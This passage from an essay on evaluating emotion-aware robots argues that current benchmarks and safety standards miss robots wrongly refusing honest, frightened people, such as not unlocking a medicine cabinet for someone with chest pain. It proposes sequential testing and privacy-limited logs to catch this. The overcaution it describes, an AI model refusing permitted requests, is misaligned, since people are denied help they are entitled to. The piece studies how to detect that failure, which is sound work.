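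The bias tests in Korpan and *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* varied who a person was, such as their age or disability, but not how the person felt. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly used questionnaires and human assessments to judge the quality of people's interactions with everyday robots. These can show whether people liked a robot, but an honest person whom the robot never refused can't know how it treated others.

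Safety standards have traditionally dealt with machinery. *From bits to atoms* (2026) divides safety into functional safety (failing components), physical safety (dangerous contact with people) and behavioural safety (bad decisions in unpredictable surroundings). Refusing an honest visitor is a failure of behavioural safety. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, made the requirements for functional safety more explicit, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). In mid-2026, the international standards body ISO was in the process of approving a new edition of ISO 13482, its standard for service robots. The new edition bases its requirements on physical contact between robots and people, and does not cover medical robots.

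IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026) extends IEEE 7014, a voluntary standard from 2024, to general-purpose AI that companies market as companions or assistants. Judging by their published descriptions, none of these benchmarks and standards requires a test that varies a person's emotion while keeping the request and the person's honesty the same. A robot could therefore meet a safety standard and score well on the benchmarks while regularly refusing frightened people.

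### Cost and privacy

A maker might object that such testing is too expensive. A trial in which 800 volunteers each spend 15 minutes with the robot would take 200 hours, plus time to recruit them and prepare the room. Testing smaller groups separately would take longer.

A sequential test can reduce the number of sessions needed. Researchers check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough, using rules that account for the repeated checking. *Physical AI* describes one such test that needed up to 32% fewer robot trials, which could reduce 800 sessions to about 544. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the method to graded results, so testers could compare how many seconds a robot delayed instead of only whether it refused.

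Simulation may help less. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that adding simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if the two closely agree, but not at all if they are unrelated. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) also studies how to combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. Both papers are about robots performing physical tasks. A simulated frightened person may not behave enough like a real one to reduce the number of real trials at all.

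The cost of evaluation is reasonable for a company that plans to sell thousands of robots that control medicines or doors, since each could repeat the same mistake for years. It is harder to justify for a toy that uses emotion only to choose a song. A small company could begin with the cheapest check, running its existing recordings with and without the emotion input and counting how many decisions change.

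A more difficult objection is that testing can invade people's privacy. To find out whether a robot makes more mistakes with disabled people or people with dark skin, testers need to know who belongs to those groups, and they need recordings of people in distress. In a home, a detailed log could become a record of moods that the owner had refused to allow, and it might include visitors who never agreed to be recorded.

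Most of the sensitive data can come from the staged trial, where volunteers can give informed consent, be paid and ask the testers to delete their recordings. Logs in the home can leave out video and visitors' names, stay on the robot and expire after a few weeks. The company can receive only totals, such as how many refusals depended on a reading. The robot shouldn't read the emotions of people who haven't agreed to it, so the logs should contain no readings of them.

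When the logs leave out the recording, a reviewer can't tell whether the visitor looked frightened or the camera misread a squint. The reviewer can still find out whether the woman had chest pain and whether the robot unlocked the cabinet, which is enough to identify a wrongful refusal.
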